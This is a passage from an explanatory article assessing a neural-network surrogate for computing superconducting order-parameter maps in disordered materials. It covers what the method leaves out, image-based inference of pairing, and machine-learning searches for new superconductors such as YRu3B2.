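The check is weakest for errors that many sites share. In the row of sites described earlier, an error common to all sites shrinks by only a fraction 1 − r per round. At r = 0.98, the error is 50 times as large as the change the check measures. Values of r this close to 1 occur near the critical temperature, where the network's limited range also makes shared errors most likely.

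The other safeguard is to give the prediction to a conventional solver as its starting guess. Nain and colleagues did this for dynamical mean-field theory, which reduces a lattice to one interacting site in a surrounding bath and repeats the calculation until the two are consistent. Within its training range, their network, trained on only 500 examples, completed a loop in about 0.16 seconds, while the conventional solver took about 35 minutes on the same processor core. Below the training temperatures, the network alone was not accurate enough, but starting the conventional solver from its output still made the calculation up to five times faster.

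Crocoll, Döding and colleagues (2026), in *GLENN*, used the same approach for superconductors in a magnetic field, because a neural network's answer is not guaranteed to be close to the true one, whereas the behaviour of a conventional solver is well understood. They used the Ginzburg–Landau equations, which describe the order parameter without following individual electrons. In their tests, the starting guess affected the final answer as well as the speed. Different guesses led the solver to different vortex patterns with different energies.

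A BdG solver that starts from a poor prediction could likewise converge to a self-consistent map that isn't the lowest-energy state. Rerunning a few samples from a uniform guess and comparing the energies would show whether this happens.

Crocoll and colleagues also trained their network without any solved examples. The equations describe the state of lowest energy, so they used the energy as the loss. Designers of a BdG surrogate could use part of this idea. After ordinary training on 24×24 samples, they could continue on larger ones, using as the loss how much one round of the loop changes the network's predictions at a few random sites. The network would then train on patterns wider than 24 sites without anyone having to solve a large sample in full, although each training step would take far more computation.

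## What the method can do for real materials and for the search for new ones

The technology can "significantly speed up the search for new stable superconductors", according to the physicists cited by www1.ru. That depends first on how much of a real material's physics the model includes, because a network trained on solutions to the model's equations also reproduces their errors. For the isolated site described earlier, the BdG equations give Δ = 0.8, although the exact value is zero. Training the network on more such sites would only bring its prediction closer to 0.8.

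### What more training examples could repair

The easiest omission to fix is the third dimension, which lets islands connect more easily. The BdG equations have the same form in three dimensions, with six neighbours per site instead of four. Diagonalising a cube with 24 sites a side would take about 14,000 times as much computation as a flat 24×24 sample, but a cube with 12 sites a side would take only 27 times as much. If disorder has shortened the coherence length to two sites, the smaller cube is still six coherence lengths across, which is probably enough for training.

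The chemistry of real materials is harder to add to the model, which has one electron orbital per site and one attraction U. Albu Mustaf, K. P. and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, used 32 orbitals for each unit cell, the smallest repeating block of the crystal. Diagonalising a sample of 24×24 such cells would take about 33,000 times as much computation as diagonalising the one-orbital grid.

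Getting the attraction between electrons right is a bigger problem than the amount of work. Albu Mustaf and colleagues first gave every orbital the same attraction and found the largest Δ in one type of ruthenium orbital. They then calculated how strongly each orbital couples to the crystal's vibrations. This gave a gap of about 0.8 millielectronvolts for a different ruthenium orbital and only 0.1 for the first. A network trained on the simpler model would rank the orbitals wrongly, however many examples it had. They had also set the strength of the uniform attraction to match the measured critical temperature, so that model could not have predicted the temperature.

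Electron pairs in real materials can also be too large for the grid, as in niobium. In YRu3B2, a compound of yttrium, ruthenium and boron, Albu Mustaf and colleagues estimate a coherence length of 57 nanometres, or more than a hundred unit cells. Even a sample of 100×100 cells would be slightly narrower than this length.

Extending the method to unconventional pairing would partly require different training data. In the copper-oxide superconductors the pairing is "d-wave", which means that Δ is defined on the links between neighbouring sites and is positive along one axis of the crystal and negative along the other. Anderson's theorem doesn't apply to such pairs, so a network trained on same-site pairing would predict superconductivity at levels of disorder that destroy it in a d-wave material. Canyellas and colleagues solve the BdG equations for d-wave pairing in a model where electrons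 on neighbouring sites also interact. Their matrix splits into two equivalent halves, each with 2N rows, as in the ordinary problem. A network could learn from such solutions to predict Δ for every link, but a physicist would first have to specify the interaction that produces the pairs.

### What needs a different calculation

Many physicists think d-wave pairing in the copper oxides comes from the repulsion between electrons. The usual mean-field equations don't produce superconductivity from same-site repulsion alone, so more of their solutions wouldn't help. *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025) goes beyond mean-field theory by using a neural network to represent the quantum state of all the electrons together. On a 144-site sample, most starting states led to a superconductor, but one led to stripes, a competing form of order.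 The paper estimates the order parameter for samples of up to 288 sites, half as many as in a Moscow training example. Building a training set of thousands of disordered samples this way would take an enormous amount of computation.

Repulsion between electrons also matters in conventional superconductors, where U is the attraction left after subtracting that repulsion. Using a smaller U would be enough if the repulsion were the same in every sample, but strong disorder slows electrons down, so they screen one another's charge less effectively and the repulsion grows. A model with a fixed U therefore overestimates pairing in the most disordered samples.

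The Hartree shift introduces another error because it draws electrons to well-filled sites in the model, whereas real electrons repel each other and spread out. In a real material, the islands could therefore form in different places. Physicists could add the average repulsion to the BdG equations and retrain the network, but accounting for the loss of pairing from poor screening requires a theory that also includes how electrons respond to one another over time.

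The method's most serious omission for predicting when a material stops superconducting is the fluctuation of the phase between islands. Training on more BdG solutions would not help, because they don't include these fluctuations. Physicists would have to either simulate the phases separately, starting from the network's map, or train the network on quantum Monte Carlo results. Those results come from samples smaller than 24×24, so the network would have to extrapolate further in size.

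### Three different tasks

Physicists use machine learning for three tasks in this field, and a network built for one of them can't simply take over another:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the state of a model | Site energies, attraction, temperature | Map of Δ |
| Infer a model from measurements | Microscope image or phase diagram | Type of pairing, energies in the model |
| Search for compounds | Chemical composition, crystal structure | Stability, critical temperature |

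The announced benefit belongs to the search for compounds, which starts from information that the Moscow network doesn't use at all.

### Inferring the pairing from images

Hložný and colleagues provide one of the more thoroughly tested examples of inference. On simulated images of niobium diselenide, their network correctly identified the type of pairing in 86 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the type, and estimated the gap size to within about 0.01 millielectronvolts on average. They had only about 50 test images per class, so the difference between 96 and 98 per cent may be a single image. The 86 per cent for one class is a clearer weakness, which they attribute to a fainter or more ambiguous signal.

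To imitate a real microscope, the physicists added two kinds of noise to the images. Gaussian noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, and the network still identified more than 85 per cent of pairings when this noise was 60 per cent as strong as the variation in the image itself. Pink noise, which changes slowly across the image, did more harm. The estimate of the gap remained almost as accurate in all the tests, but the error in the angle that describes a mixture of pairings grew up to eightfold at the highest noise level.

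The network has not yet been applied to measured images. Its training images also each contain only a single non-magnetic impurity in an otherwise perfect layer. The estimate of the gap matters most for disordered films, but Hložný and colleagues expect it to become less reliable when there are many impurities. They expect the type of pairing to remain recognisable.

Variations in Δ are harder to infer than its overall size. Khosravian, Koch and Lado (2023), in *Hamiltonian learning with real-space impurity tomography in topological moiré superconductors*, simulated slightly misaligned stacked layers, so that Δ and the magnetism vary in a regular pattern. They trained a neural network on 5,400 examples and tested it on 600. Given one image of an impurity, the network correctly identified the sample's phase, out of three possible phases, 96.3 per cent of the time, or 88.7 per cent with the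 strongest noise. With three images of impurities in different places, the accuracies were 100 and 99.7 per cent.

Finding how much Δ varied was harder. A convolutional network failed at this in two of the three phases. A simpler network succeeded after the researchers compressed each image into a few numbers describing the pattern around the impurity. Even then, noise affected the estimates for Δ more than those for the magnetism. The variation was also regular and described by one number, whereas a disordered film can have a different Δ at every point.

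Noronha, Canabarro and colleagues (2025) did include random disorder in *Predicting topological invariants and unconventional superconducting pairing from density of states*, as magnetic impurities on a 30×30 grid. Their network predicted the Bott index, a whole number that classifies samples as the Chern number does but also works without a regular crystal. Trained only on clean samples, the network reproduced the phase map of disordered ones fairly well. But near the transition, some disordered samples had an index of 1, which never occurs in the clean training set, so the network couldn't predict it. Training on disordered samples raised its accuracy away from the transition, where classification is easiest, to above 99.5 per cent.

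All of these networks learned from simulations, so they also reproduce the errors of the equations behind them. Ulitko, Yasinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Predicting parameters of a model cuprate superconductor using machine learning* by training a network on phase diagrams from mean-field theory and checking it on diagrams from Monte Carlo simulations. They report accurate predictions for all the parameters, except in regions where changing a parameter barely alters the diagram. The Moscow physicists could run a similar test with a few Monte Carlo samples of up to 400 sites, which would show how much of the network's error comes from mean-field theory.

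### Searching for compounds

Researchers have found more than 7,000 superconductors, mostly by chance, and theorists have successfully predicted only about 20. These figures come from the physicist Päivi Törmä in Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more*. Törmä leads SuperC, a consortium that hopes to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033.

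One of its searches began with LaRu3Si2, which superconducts at up to about 7.8 kelvin. Its ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2*, screened compounds with the same crystal structure and found 3,063 that should be stable. They predicted that 428 of these would superconduct above 1 kelvin, the highest at about 15 kelvin.

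Albu Mustaf and colleagues then made one of the candidates, YRu3B2, along with the closely related LuRu3B2, which contains lutetium instead of yttrium. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and checked the crystal structure with X-rays. Measurements of magnetism, heat capacity and resistance all showed superconductivity, at 0.81 kelvin in YRu3B2 and 0.95 kelvin in LuRu3B2. The magnetic measurements indicated that at least 90 per cent of each sample was superconducting, which rules out a small impurity as the source.

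The original screening missed LuRu3B2 because its calculated vibrations suggested that the crystal might be unstable at low temperatures. The search therefore had one direct success and a second, LuRu3B2, only after re-examination.

The predicted temperatures were too high. The paper's introduction gives 3.37 kelvin for YRu3B2 and 1.88 for LuRu3B2, but its detailed calculation gives 1.88 for YRu3B2 and 3.27 for LuRu3B2. The detailed figures are probably the intended ones, since the same calculation gives stronger coupling in LuRu3B2. They are 2.3 and 3.4 times the measured values, but they correctly rank LuRu3B2 above YRu3B2.

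Much of the gap could come from the repulsion between electrons. In the McMillan formula, a standard way to estimate critical temperatures,

Tc ∝ exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ))]

where λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations, and μ* represents the repulsion. For YRu3B2, λ is 0.477. Raising μ* from 0.10 to 0.14 then cuts the critical temperature by more than half. Albu Mustaf and colleagues used 0.10 for their prediction and found that matching the measurements would take about 0.14 for YRu3B2 and 0.17 for LuRu3B2. Physicists usually choose μ* from a customary range instead of calculating it, so an uncertainty of a factor of two is hard to avoid.

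A second machine-learning prediction was also too high. In 2025, Nepal and Wang published a model that estimates critical temperatures for boron and carbon compounds. It predicted 2.121 kelvin for YRu3B2. Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues independently made the compound and found a critical temperature of 0.63 kelvin from its heat capacity and 0.7 kelvin from its resistance (*YRu3B2*, 2025). *From Data to Discovery*, the abstract of a talk on such searches, says that the limited accuracy of existing models holds back machine learning for superconductors.

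Still, the models picked out a compound that proved to be a superconductor, which is the purpose of a first screening. Törmä expects machine learning to extend such screening to billions of materials. That would help most if some of them have much higher critical temperatures, but two materials that superconduct only below 1 kelvin are little evidence of whether any do.

### Where defects enter the search

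None of these searches needed a map of Δ. An electron in YRu3B2 travels about 18.5 nanometres, or about 34 unit cells, between collisions. Disorder this weak should leave Δ almost uniform rather than broken into islands, and defects should hardly change the critical temperature, according to Anderson's theorem. The two groups' samples fit this loosely. Judging by its resistance, the sample made by Winiarski and colleagues had fewer defects than the other, but its critical temperature was slightly lower, so defects are unlikely to have lowered it.

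Defects probably do weaken the supercurrent. The penetration depth is how far a magnetic field reaches into a superconductor, and the superfluid stiffness is proportional to one over its square. Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculate an ideal depth of about 33 nanometres for YRu3B2, but the depth estimated from its critical fields is 198 nanometres. Taken at face value, the stiffness is about 37 times lower than in the ideal case. They list disorder as one possible reason, alongside the approximations in both estimates. Formulas for uniform dirty metals can handle disorder this weak. A network becomes useful for compounds or films where disorder is strong enough to make Δ uneven.

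The announcement uses the word "stable", which in a search for compounds usually means that the crystal won't decompose or distort into another structure. The Moscow network can't judge this, because its grid has no atoms that could move. If "stable" instead means that superconductivity survives defects, the network is much more relevant.

### What this network could contribute

The clearest use is gathering statistics over many large random samples. For example, a physicist might want to know how often islands form a connected path across a 100×100 sample at a given strength of disorder. Measuring a probability near one half to within a percentage point takes about 2,500 samples. At the speeds assumed earlier, solving them on one computer would take about 41 years by diagonalisation and more than two years by the kernel polynomial method. A network that takes a second per sample would finish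 in 42 minutes, though the physicist would still have to check some of its results against exact solutions.

The same speed would help in designing patterns of defects, which HSE University presents as a possible way to raise critical temperatures. A 24×24 grid with impurities on half its sites has about 10¹⁷² possible arrangements, far too many to test. But a neural network also makes it easy to calculate how a small change in each site's energy would affect Δ everywhere. A program could use this to improve a pattern step by step instead of testing random ones.

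Such a program tends to find the network's mistakes, because a pattern for which the network wrongly predicts a large Δ looks like a success. The best patterns would therefore need a full BdG solution before anyone relied on them. The program would also have to search for high stiffness as well as a large average Δ. Finally, the pattern has to be possible to make. Noronha and colleagues point out that experimenters can move individual magnetic atoms on a surface, but in most films they can control only the amount of disorder and roughly how it clusters.

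The network could also help physicists compare theory with microscope images of films. The comparison would have to be statistical, as in the work of Lemarié and colleagues. Physicists would generate thousands of maps at different strengths of disorder and find which strength gives the same spread of values and typical island size as the image. A tunnelling microscope doesn't measure Δ itself, so a careful comparison would also require one diagonalisation for each of a smaller set of maps. Noise tests by Hložný and colleagues suggest that slow distortions across an image can look like islands, so the simulated images should include these distortions too.

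### What ranking candidates would require

To rank compounds, the network would need results from other calculations. Physicists would first have to establish that each crystal is stable, then calculate its orbitals and hopping energies, the attraction for each orbital minus the repulsion, and the site energies produced by the defects most likely to form. They would also have to retrain the network for this richer model. They would then use its map of Δ to calculate the stiffness and the phase fluctuations, and from those the temperature at which resistance disappears.

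The strength of the attraction, U, needs the most careful estimate. In the BCS formula, if N·U is 0.25, lowering U by 10 per cent lowers the critical temperature by more than a third. For a weakly disordered compound, an error of that size far outweighs anything a map of Δ could add, so the network would do little to improve the ranking. It could help late in a search, when only a few compounds remain and they are intended for thin, strongly disordered films. Before using it for that, physicists would want to test the whole chain of calculations on a known superconductor, against measurements of the same film at several levels of disorder.
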